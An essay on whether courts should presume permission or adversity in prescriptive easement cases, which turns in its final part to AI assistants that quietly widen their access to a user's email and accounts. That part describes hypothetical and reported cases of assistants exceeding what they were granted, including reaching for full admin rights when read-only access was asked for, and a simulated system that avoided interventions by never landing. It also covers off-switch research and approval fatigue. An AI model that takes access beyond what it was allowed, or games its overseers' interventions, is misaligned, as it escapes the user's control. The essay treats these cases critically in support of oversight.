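The classic statement comes from *Weaver v. Pitts*, a North Carolina decision of 1926. "The law should, and does encourage acts of neighborly courtesy," the court said. An owner who quietly lets a neighbour use a path, at no harm to herself and to his great convenience, should not lose her rights by it. She should have to go to law only when his use is clearly adverse. Washington's judges quoted this passage in *Roediger* in 1946, and the Washington Supreme Court relied on it again in *Gamboa*. It also borrowed a phrase from a 1945 case, that owners should not need a "dog-in-the-manger attitude" to protect their title. (The dog in the fable lies on hay that it can't eat and keeps the ox away from it.)

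The argument is strong when the use does the owner no harm. Suppose the lane saves Ben a mile each way and his driving doesn't bother Ada. Both have reason to let it continue. But if twenty years of driving will burden her land for ever, a careful owner will put up a gate or call a lawyer. The *Restatement*, which on the whole favours prescription, concedes that prescription "discourages neighborly conduct and accommodation". *Balancing Interests* points out that owners must also bear the expense of watching their land. If a court presumes permission, Ben still keeps the benefit of twenty years' access and owes nothing for it.

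This reasoning assumes that Ada was being kind. She may have kept quiet because she thought Ben had a right of way, or because she dreaded a row, and in either case a court would be wrong to presume that she was doing him a favour. *Weaver* also concerned "uncultivated land", where somebody on a path does no damage. Washington's judges now apply the same reasoning to a driveway beside a working grape farm. Putting up with daily traffic there takes more generosity, so a court should want better evidence of it.

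### What the claimant stands to lose

Ben may have bought his house, and a bank may have lent him the money, because they could see a drive up to the door. The *Restatement* gives people's reliance on long-standing use as a reason for prescription, which protects buyers and lenders by bringing the title into line with what they can see on the ground. A court that calls the use a favour after twenty years takes away something Ben had reasonably come to count on, even if he never owned it.

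Evidence is also lost over time. Inaraja Vera reports that one of the main reasons courts presume adversity is that it would be unfair to make a litigant prove a negative.

Ada could have settled the matter with one sentence. Ben could have spoken up too, but the legal presumption determines which of them needs to. If the law presumes adversity, Ada must tell Ben that he is welcome to use the lane for now, which is a friendly thing to say. If it presumes permission, Ben must tell Ada that he has a right to the lane and she can't close it, which is likely to start a quarrel. A rule meant to encourage courtesy in owners therefore requires some rudeness from claimants, and this is a serious weakness in an argument based on neighbourliness. Most people in either position don't know they need to speak.

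A broad enough presumption would also defeat most claims. Lord Justice Dillon made this point about toleration in *Mills v Silver*, and Singer, writing for Harvard Law School, makes it about presumptions. Singer accepts that courts which dislike prescriptive easements can abolish them by presuming permission, but thinks they "should be aware of what they are doing".

In Washington, a claimant can still win a prescriptive easement if he laid out the road himself or interfered with the owner's use, so the presumption of permission has not quite abolished these easements. But it excludes people who peacefully shared an existing road, and they are the usual claimants.

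Singer also imagines a state that presumes permission when somebody uses land but not when somebody occupies it, and *Balancing Interests* notes that some states already make this distinction. In such a state, a man who fenced off Ada's lane and kept her out would have a presumption in his favour, but a man who shared the lane with her would have to overcome a presumption that she had permitted it. The distinction is defensible as a matter of evidence, because owners rarely let a neighbour fence them out as a courtesy. But, as in Oregon, it makes the more considerate man's claim harder to prove.

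### Does every visitor have permission?

Singer also objects that the presumption unsettles the law of trespass. In most states, that law presumes that a person who enters somebody else's land has no permission. The owner's words or custom can rebut this. A shopkeeper who opens her doors invites customers in, and a canvasser may knock on a front door. Some states also let hunters into undeveloped forest unless the owner has put up signs. Singer argues that if courts now presume permission, they may have made most entries lawful until the owner clearly says otherwise.

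The wording of *Gamboa* is open to this criticism. The court first presumed that anyone who enters another person's land has the owner's permission, and only then limited the presumption to three situations. Without those limits, a stranger who cut across Ada's field this morning would be presumed to have had her permission.

One possible reply is that years of shared use provide evidence of the owner's attitude, which a single entry does not. When Ben first appears on the lane, Ada has had no chance to react, so her silence means nothing. After she has watched him drive past for ten years, a court can reasonably infer that she doesn't mind. The court can do this in an easement case and still treat a stranger who enters for the first time as a trespasser. Singer leaves open whether courts can distinguish repeated entries from limited ones.

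This reply works only if the owner knew about the use. The Clarks knew, because they saw the Gamboas driving home, but John Riley, the absent owner in Alabama, may never have heard of the duck hunter on his road. Singer's objection is therefore stronger against Alabama's presumption than against Washington's.

Even when Ada knows that Ben is using the lane, her silence becomes better evidence that she doesn't mind only as his use continues. If it takes ten years of silence to justify inferring permission, Ben has by then completed Washington's prescriptive period. Courts avoid this problem by treating the permission as having existed from the start, but they are then guessing about the time for which they have the least evidence.

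### Cattle in Shasta County

Supporters of each presumption predict how owners will behave, and both predictions depend on owners knowing the law. One side fears that owners will put up fences if they can lose land by staying silent. The other expects owners to learn to say that they are only doing a favour.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, studied how much the law mattered to rural neighbours in Shasta County, in northern California. The article became part of his book *Order Without Law* (1991). He was testing an example by the economist Ronald Coase, in which a rancher's cattle damage a farmer's crops. If bargaining costs nothing, a change in who must pay for the damage will not change how many cattle the rancher keeps or how much fencing he builds, because the two neighbours will strike a deal that leads to the same result.

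Shasta County was a good place to look because the rule there kept changing. Most of the county was "open range", where a cattle owner did not have to pay for damage if his animals strayed by accident onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's governing board had been able to "close" the range in particular areas, and it had done so dozens of times. In a closed area, the owner had to pay for the damage even if he had been careful.

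Ellickson conducted 73 interviews, mostly in the summer of 1982. He talked to 28 landowners in the countryside north-east of Redding, the county's largest city, most of them in or near an area where the board had closed the range in 1973. He also interviewed judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters, county officials and fence contractors, and checked people's accounts against court files and aerial photographs.

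Every landowner he interviewed had found somebody else's animals on his land at least once. One hay farmer had found them almost weekly in 1973. A neighbour's roaming cattle ate seven tons of hay that a horse breeder had stacked on an unfenced part of his property. Yet people usually treated lost grass as trivial if the owner fetched the cattle within a day or two. "My family believes in 'live and let live,'" one farmer said.

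Changes in the law did not affect the quality of the fences between farms and ranches. Coase's example predicts this because neighbours would bargain around the legal rule, but Ellickson found that they ignored the rule instead. They did so because legal rules are expensive to learn and enforce, and because people who must go on dealing with each other can enforce informal rules. They kept mental accounts of who owed whom.

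If Ada is like these landowners, a presumption she has never heard of won't lead her to put up a gate. The prediction about fences is then much weaker, and so is the hope that owners will learn to speak up. But the point about fairness becomes stronger, because "live and let live" is close to what American judges mean by neighbourly accommodation, and it seems harsh to take a right from somebody who was following the ordinary custom of the place. Still, such a custom doesn't show what neighbours think they owe each other after twenty years. People who keep mental accounts might well think that Ada had waited too long to close the lane.

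Ellickson acknowledged the limits of his interviews. His sample of 28 landowners was small and not random. He had looked for people who owned cattle, had suffered from strays, or had campaigned for or against closing the range. They were probably older and wealthier than their neighbours, and he suspected a few of distorting past events to make themselves look better.

His work also has a limit when applied to easements. Stray cattle cause a small loss that usually ends when somebody takes them home, but a right of way can permanently reduce a property's value. Owners who ignore the law about stray cattle may therefore still consult a lawyer about a right of way, especially when they sell or want to build, as John Wels found when he needed permits for his cabin in Oregon.

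The law had some effect even on the cattle owners. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, an essay on *Order Without Law*, distinguishes "traditionalist" cattlemen, who could not afford fences, from "modernists", who already had them. When the county closed the range, the traditionalists gave up their grazing leases in the area, while the modernists carried on as before. *Beastly Neighbors*, another review of the book, notes that Ellickson himself sometimes suggests that law influences informal ways of keeping order. The historian Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, criticises both Ellickson and Coase for relying on models of rational economic man.

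A legal rule probably changes behaviour when it threatens a large loss and the people affected hear about it. A timber company with 20,000 acres has lawyers to tell it about prescription, which Ada does not, and it can respond with gates and permits. So the warning about fences is most realistic for large commercial owners, who are the hardest to think of as kind neighbours.

These works are all about livestock, and none measures the effect of a presumption about easements. A direct test might compare fences, written permissions and lawsuits before and after a state changed its presumption, as West Virginia did in 2010. Ellickson mentions a broadly similar study by Vogel of how closing the range affected farm production in California between 1850 and 1877.

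### A hundred unexplained lanes

If neither presumption changes what people do, a court could ask which one does less harm when it is wrong. The following invented figures show how the answer depends on the facts.

Take 100 lanes like Ada's, where nobody has any evidence about permission. Suppose that 60 of the neighbours began using them as a courtesy and 40 did not. If a court wrongly gives an easement over a kind owner's land, she loses 10. If it wrongly refuses an easement to a claimant who never had permission, he loses 25, because his house is worth much less without the lane. (The units might be thousands of pounds.)

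If the court presumes adversity, the claimants win all 100 cases and 60 of those results are wrong, for a total harm of 60 × 10 = 600. If it presumes permission, the owners win every case and 40 results are wrong, for a total harm of 40 × 25 = 1,000. Presuming adversity therefore does less harm, even though most of the uses began as courtesies.

More generally, let *c* be the share of uses that began in courtesy, *O* the owner's loss and *K* the claimant's. Presuming adversity causes less loss when *cO* is smaller than (1 − *c*)*K*, or equivalently when *c* is smaller than *K*/(*O* + *K*). With the figures above, this threshold is 25/35, or about 71 per cent, so the court should presume permission only if more than about 71 of the 100 uses began in courtesy.

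Modest changes in the figures can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Uses that began in courtesy | Owner's loss | Claimant's loss | Cost of presuming adversity | Cost of presuming permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 10 | 25 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Neighbours who are close friends | 80 | 10 | 25 | 800 | 500 |
| Claimants who have another way in | 60 | 10 | 10 | 600 | 400 |
| Owners who want to build on the lane | 60 | 20 | 25 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

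This gives some support to rules that vary with the circumstances. Alabama's exception for a claimant with no other vehicle access makes sense because such a person has a lot to lose. But an owner is also more likely to let somebody through as a courtesy if that person has no other way home. Suppose that 80 of 100 such uses began in courtesy, and that each claimant wrongly denied an easement would lose 50, while each owner wrongly burdened with one would lose 10. Losses would total 800 if the law presumed adversity and 1,000 if it presumed permission, so the exception would still be worthwhile.

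The calculation gives a trespasser's loss the same weight as a kind owner's, which many people would dispute. Donald Morgan, who wrote *Balancing Interests* as a law student, thinks it "seems inherently unfair" to reward somebody just for trespassing for long enough. Anyone who gave the claimant's loss no weight would always presume permission. But the objection to rewarding trespass is an objection to prescription itself, and it would apply even if no owner had ever been generous.

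The example also leaves out incentives. If presuming adversity leads some owners to close their lanes, the court should count the harm to neighbours who lose access and the cost of the gates. If it leads owners to send friendly letters giving permission, fewer lanes will be used without explanation and courts will make fewer mistakes. Presuming permission might encourage claimants to ask for a deed at the outset or to provoke a dispute.

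Ben and Ada could also bargain after the judgment. If the lane is worth 25 to him and an easement would cost her only 10, he could buy one and use the lane despite the court's mistake. But neither can deal with anyone else. Ellickson notes that even economists who had once thought such negotiations easy came to accept that they can be costly, because each side may hold out for a better deal. The neighbours may also hate each other by then. The Gamboas refused to pay the Clarks a dollar a day.

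### Making the claimant pay

Even a claimant who overcame Morgan's presumption of permission would have to show need or pay. Morgan wants prescription to help landlocked owners who can't claim a common-law way of necessity.

A presumption of permission would often prevent prescription from helping people who need access. If Ada silently tolerated Ben's driving on the lane for twenty years, Ben may be unable to prove adversity, in which case the court will not consider how badly he needs the lane or whether he is willing to pay for it. Under a German way of necessity, by contrast, the claimant's right does not depend on the neighbour's past attitude.

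Payment would be more useful with the opposite presumption. If every claimant in the original 100 lanes got an easement but had to pay the owner 10, the payment would fully compensate the 60 kind owners. The 40 claimants who should have had an easement for free would each pay 10 too much, so the errors would cost 400, which is less than under either presumption without payment. This assumes that judges can set the right price and that Ada doesn't mind a forced sale.

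Inaraja Vera doubts another scholar's suggestion that people who acquire very broad easements should pay for them. He finds it hard to reconcile with adverse possession, which can give a person full ownership for nothing. A California appeal court required such payment in 1983 in *Warsaw v. Chicago Metallic Ceilings, Inc.*, where lorries had been using a neighbour's land to reach and leave a loading dock. The state's Supreme Court rejected the requirement the following year.

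His objection is less persuasive if the reason for making claimants pay is that the owner may only have been kind. Owners often let neighbours cross their land as a courtesy but rarely let them take it over, so that reason applies more strongly to a right of way than to full ownership, even though a right of way is worth less.

### Two proposals to change the rules

England's Law Commission considered abolishing prescription altogether, and accepted in *Making land work* (2011) that it can penalise generous owners. An earlier committee had recommended abolition in 1966, by a narrow majority. But most respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to keep prescription, and the Commission agreed. It noted that some places had abolished both prescription and implied easements, and had then needed new laws to supply rights that people had forgotten to put in their deeds.

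The Commission therefore proposed a simpler form of prescription. It would protect a tolerant owner no better than the current law does, because she would still need to tell her neighbour that he had permission. A simpler law might make it easier for her to learn that she needs to do this.

The Commission also recommended that section 62 of the Law of Property Act 1925 should no longer be able to turn a permission into a permanent easement when land is sold, which would help generous owners directly. Suppose Ada had owned Ben's house and rented it to him, and had let him use her lane as a favour. If she later sold him the house and her lawyer forgot to exclude section 62, Ben could acquire a right of way. This punishes courtesy more plainly than the rule about silence does, because Ada expressly gave Ben permission and never meant it to be permanent. Oxford University Press, which reports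 the recommendation, quotes the Commission's description of the section as "a trap for the unwary". According to *Freehold covenants and the potential flaws* (2017), Parliament was soon to consider the Commission's proposals. However, the old rules in section 2 of the Prescription Act were still in force in 2024.

Inaraja Vera proposes merging prescription with adverse possession. As part of that plan, he advises states that want to restrict such claims to be cautious about presuming adversity, particularly where the claimant wants broad control of the land. He takes no position on abolition.

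The advice is sensible in that the owner has more to lose from a broad right, but a broad use is also less likely to be a courtesy. Ada might let Ben drive past for twenty years to be nice, but she would hardly let him park lorries all over her field. In the example of the 100 lanes, broader use means a larger loss for the owner but fewer courteous uses, so either presumption could cause less loss overall. Italian judges give more weight to the lower likelihood of courtesy, treating long and substantial use as a sign that the owner was not merely tolerating it.

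Inaraja Vera would also exempt people who had already begun using the land when a reform took effect. Michael O'Dell had no such protection in West Virginia, where he lost his easement under a rule the court adopted in his own case. If a legislature had made the same change on Inaraja Vera's terms, the new rule would not have applied to him.

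## How could a person tolerate an AI system's crossings without creating an entitlement?

An AI system could not gain an easement over Ada's lane, however often it used it, because it owns no land for the easement to serve and the law does not recognise it as a person who could own any. But Ben might gain one by sending robots. In *London Tara* the coach drivers' journeys counted in the hotel's favour because they were bringing its guests. A machine that carries Ben's shopping is an easier case, since nobody can say that it uses the lane for its own convenience. If it ran only at night without lights, Ada could answer that the use was secret. If she had told Ben he could drive home that way, a court would have to decide whether her permission covered the machine. These are predictions based on cases about people and vehicles.

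Most AI systems work in people's files, email and accounts, not on their land. Suppose Ada asks an AI assistant to put her farm's invoices in order. One is missing, so the assistant searches her email for it, although she had not mentioned her email. She notices, finds the result useful and says nothing. By autumn the assistant opens her email for every task, and its operator treats this as part of the service.

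The law of easements does not govern this, so the comparison is only an analogy. But Ada has much the same problem as she had with Ben. She wants to allow something today and still be free to refuse it next month.

### Fences and firewalls

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Andrew Critch (2022) uses "boundary" for both kinds of place. He means something that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings, and is more than an arbitrary rule. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and the firewall around a local computer network. Some boundaries have a procedure for crossing them. For example, in a culture where people don't touch each other uninvited, a man who wants to hug his boss should ask first.

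Critch is mainly interested in bargaining, where theories usually assume that each side has a fixed position to fall back on if the talks fail. He points out that this assumption holds only if something protects the position from what happens during the talks. For many people, that protected position is their home.

He does not discuss easements or long silence, so the comparison with Ada's lane is not his. It is imperfect because Ada can see a car go past her window but can't see most of what an assistant opens. Some of the reasons for prescription also don't apply to an assistant. One is that Ben may have bought his house because he could see a drive up to it, and an assistant has no home that depends on access. Another is that witnesses forget what neighbours said forty years ago, a problem an operator can avoid by keeping a log.

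There is therefore little reason to let an assistant's crossings become a right, as English law would let Ben's. The American idea of neighbourly accommodation is closer to what Ada wants, because it treats her silence as permission she can withdraw. But that permission would cover every crossing until she withdrew it, and she may want to overlook one search of her email without authorising the next. The French rule suits her best, because it does not treat toleration as an offer.

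### What a robot can learn from being left alone

Engineers have often treated silence as information. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) mentions earlier work that treated choosing not to give feedback as a kind of feedback. A simple mathematical model shows when this is reasonable.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot that is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can carry out a planned action at once, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait while she decides whether to switch it off or let it go ahead.

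Suppose, using invented figures, that the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and she knows whether the action is good for her, she will allow it if it is and stop it if it isn't, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot should therefore wait, and if she leaves the switch alone, it can conclude that the action is good for her.

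That conclusion holds only if her choice depends on the action. If she lets 97 plans in 100 go ahead whatever they are, waiting is worth only 0.97 × 2 = 1.94, slightly less than acting at once, and the robot learns nothing from her silence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a random response is never better than the better of the other two choices. A robot built this way therefore has less reason to consult an inattentive supervisor.

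The robot in the game also announces its plan and waits for an answer. Ada's silence after an announcement means more than her silence about a search she never noticed.

Even an announcement may not give her the facts she needs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, but only the assistant knows which system the deletion code is for. The four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of -5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new system, for a payoff of -1.

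If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one. She will then sometimes agree to code that doesn't work, because she can't tell whether it does. Agreeing is a sensible bet, but it doesn't show that this particular code was any good.

In this example, always asking is worth 1 on average. The best arrangement, in which the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, is worth 1.75. So requiring the assistant to always ask can make the outcome worse, even though the human is perfectly rational. But the model assumes that the assistant wants exactly what Ada wants. If she is not sure of that, she might reasonably give up the extra 0.75.

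Both games also assume that objecting takes no effort. *MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots from human interventions, instead assumes that a person steps in only when she expects her own action to be considerably better than the robot's. How much better it must be depends on how much effort stepping in takes. Her silence may then mean only that objecting wasn't worth the trouble, as it often did for Shasta County landowners when a neighbour's cow ate their grass.

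A system that learns only to avoid objections can go badly wrong. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor intervenes if it descends too fast near the ground. When trained with one existing method, the craft avoided interventions by staying away from the ground altogether, so it never landed. The paper's method did better by also using what the system had learned before the interventions began. When a supervisor objects to only a few things, many habits will pass without objection, including some she would dislike.

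### Twenty silent crossings

Suppose Ada's assistant opens her email 20 times when its task does not require it, and she says nothing. Assume she objects to every unwelcome crossing she sees and to no others. Assume also that the 20 crossings are either all welcome or all unwelcome, and that the two were equally likely beforehand.

She is certain to stay silent if the crossings are welcome, but if they are unwelcome, she stays silent only if she misses all 20. The odds that they are welcome are therefore 1 divided by the chance that she misses all 20.

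If she has an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing each of 20 crossings, the chance that she misses them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The odds that the crossings are welcome rise from even to about 8 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that she never looks at the assistant's log and a 10 per cent chance that she reads all of it. Each crossing still has a 10 per cent chance of being seen. But the chance that she misses all 20 is now 90 per cent, so the odds rise only to about 1.1 to 1. Another thousand silent crossings would not raise them further, because if she isn't reading the log she will miss those too.

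If an operator made the first assumption when the second was true, they would be 89 per cent confident of Ada's approval when 53 per cent confidence was justified. The second assumption is probably closer to how people treat logs, since someone who has never opened a log is unlikely to see a random tenth of its entries.

Reluctance to object weakens the inference further. If Ada has an independent 10 per cent chance of seeing each crossing but objects to only half of the unwelcome ones she sees, the odds after 20 silences are about 2.8 to 1.

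English and Australian judges sometimes treat an owner as knowing what she would have discovered with reasonable care. That makes some sense for a field, which she can walk round in an afternoon, but it would be a bad rule for an AI assistant that can open hundreds of files during her lunch break. Her silence about the assistant's access should count as acquiescence only if she actually knew about it.

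### When people do answer

If the assistant asks permission every time, which is the obvious remedy, people get used to saying yes. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming assistant, asked users to approve individual actions unless they had chosen another setting. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that the assistant presented for approval.

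Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At some point in each session, the text of one request was switched to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

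Anthropic published these results to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they were not working on their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers did so much worse after dozens of requests.

The figures also give a rough idea of how informative an approval is. If people approve 97 per cent of harmless commands and 86.4 per cent of dangerous ones, each approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12. This calculation combines real users with paid testers, so it is only an illustration. A lawyer would still call the click express permission, but it is weak evidence that the person had thought about what she was permitting.

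A similar change may happen over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI systems had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth. Their comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about all code.

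Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they didn't directly measure the code's quality. If the AI systems had improved, the extra approvals may have been justified. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) describes the change in approvals as small and suggests it may be too small to show up in the vocabulary of reviewers' comments. If so, an operator reading back through the comments may struggle to tell careful approvals from tired ones.

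Experienced users give an AI system more freedom but still pay attention to it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of the same programming assistant. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. Anthropic suggests that they had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something went wrong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some of the rise in sessions without manual approval may come from users changing the default settings to match their preferences.

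Someone who changes that setting gives permission in advance rather than tolerating a crossing she never allowed. But such permissions can be very broad and last a long time. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users had either switched off the requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands to the computer's operating system.

### What Ada should say

Ada could tell the assistant that it may search her email for July's invoices until Friday, but must not send or delete anything. This is express permission, limited in purpose and time. It resembles telling Ben "you're welcome to use it for now", which would have protected her against him, but she has to be more precise with the assistant.

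A vague permission could help her with Ben, because it might also cover his guests' minibuses, but giving an assistant a vague permission lets it do more. Anthropic describes a user who asked its assistant to set up read-only access to billing. The assistant tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check stopped it. The user would have had a weaker complaint if they had told it to "sort out the billing access".

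Tara's licence ended when its neighbour's hotel changed owners, and the traffic that continued afterwards created a right of way. An assistant's access should therefore stop when its permission runs out. If it continues by mistake, the extra weeks should not count towards an entitlement.

Ada should also be able to read a written record of what she has allowed and cancel any permission in it. Mr Angiers's letter about the driveway in Niagara Falls settled a dispute fifteen years after he signed it. The record should include her refusals too, so that the assistant does not treat a request she turned down in March as new in April.

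In the land cases there was a good argument for making Ada speak first, because only she knew whether she was doing Ben a favour. With an assistant, the operator knows what the assistant has opened and can easily tell her. The operator should therefore have to show that Ada knew about a crossing before relying on her silence, and even then her silence should excuse only that crossing.

The assistant could ask Ada once, at the start, with a list of the places it expects to go, and ask again if it needed to go somewhere else. This would be better than messaging her about every file, because the rejection rates suggest that people think harder about plans than about single actions. Some crossings are too trivial to ask about, like the boy's climb over the fence to fetch his football.

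Caution has a drawback in the off-switch game too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. Ada should save the strictest terms for actions she can't undo, such as payments.

### A new assistant under the old name

Ada's permission was for the assistant she had at the time. The operator may replace the model behind it without changing its name, or sell the business to a company she doesn't know. Courts disagree about whether a sale ends a permission to use land, but she can settle this in advance by saying that her permission ends if the operator changes.

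Ada has another reason to reconsider after an upgrade. The four AI systems that Yu and colleagues analysed individually all received updates during 2025, so a reviewer who had a good experience with a system in January may have approved code from a rather different one in June. An upgrade can also make a system worse at something it used to do well, or enable it to do things Ada never thought to forbid.

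*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises app designers to give priority to recent implicit feedback, because people's tastes change, and warns that even small changes to an app's interface can noticeably alter the feedback it receives. Ada's silence under last year's design is therefore a poor guide to what she would accept under this year's.

If a person had to renew all her permissions after every minor update, she would soon approve the renewals without reading them. It would be more sensible to require renewal only when the operator changes, when the system can do something significantly new, or when her data will go somewhere else. The old permission should then lapse until she answers.

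### When stopping is expensive

Even with all these terms in place, Ada may find them too disruptive to use. Suppose she has properly authorised the assistant to pay her suppliers, and it has done so for two years. Her bookkeeper has retired, and the suppliers have come to expect their money the same day. Neither the assistant nor its operator has any right to keep using her bank account, but if she removes the assistant, nobody will be there to pay the feed merchant the next day.

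Estoppel would deal with only part of this. The operator might say that it had relied on Ada's permission, as the Taylors did in Kentucky, by designing a service around access to her account. She could reply that her permission said from the start that she could end it at any time, much as Stamper had allowed his neighbours to use the road only while he was living. That would be a good answer to the operator, but it wouldn't help with her own reliance on the assistant. She has lost the means of doing without it, even though nobody is holding her to a promise.

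Critch's point about bargaining applies here, because Ada's refusal is worth only as much as the position she would go back to. To protect that position, she needs a list of what she owes that she can read without the assistant, and somebody who still knows how to make the payments.

Ada can also borrow Lord Bingham's idea of closing the land on occasional days. If she takes the assistant off the account for one day every three months and pays the bills herself, she will find out what problems stopping would cause while she can still fix them. She would close the lane to show Ben that she could, but she takes the assistant off the account to check that she can still manage without it.

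She might also agree to give the operator two weeks' notice before ending access, so that everyone can make other arrangements, unless something goes wrong and she needs to end it at once. A notice period is itself a small entitlement, so it should cover only access she expressly granted. If the assistant started accessing her email on its own, she should be able to block it immediately, even if she had known about it for a year.
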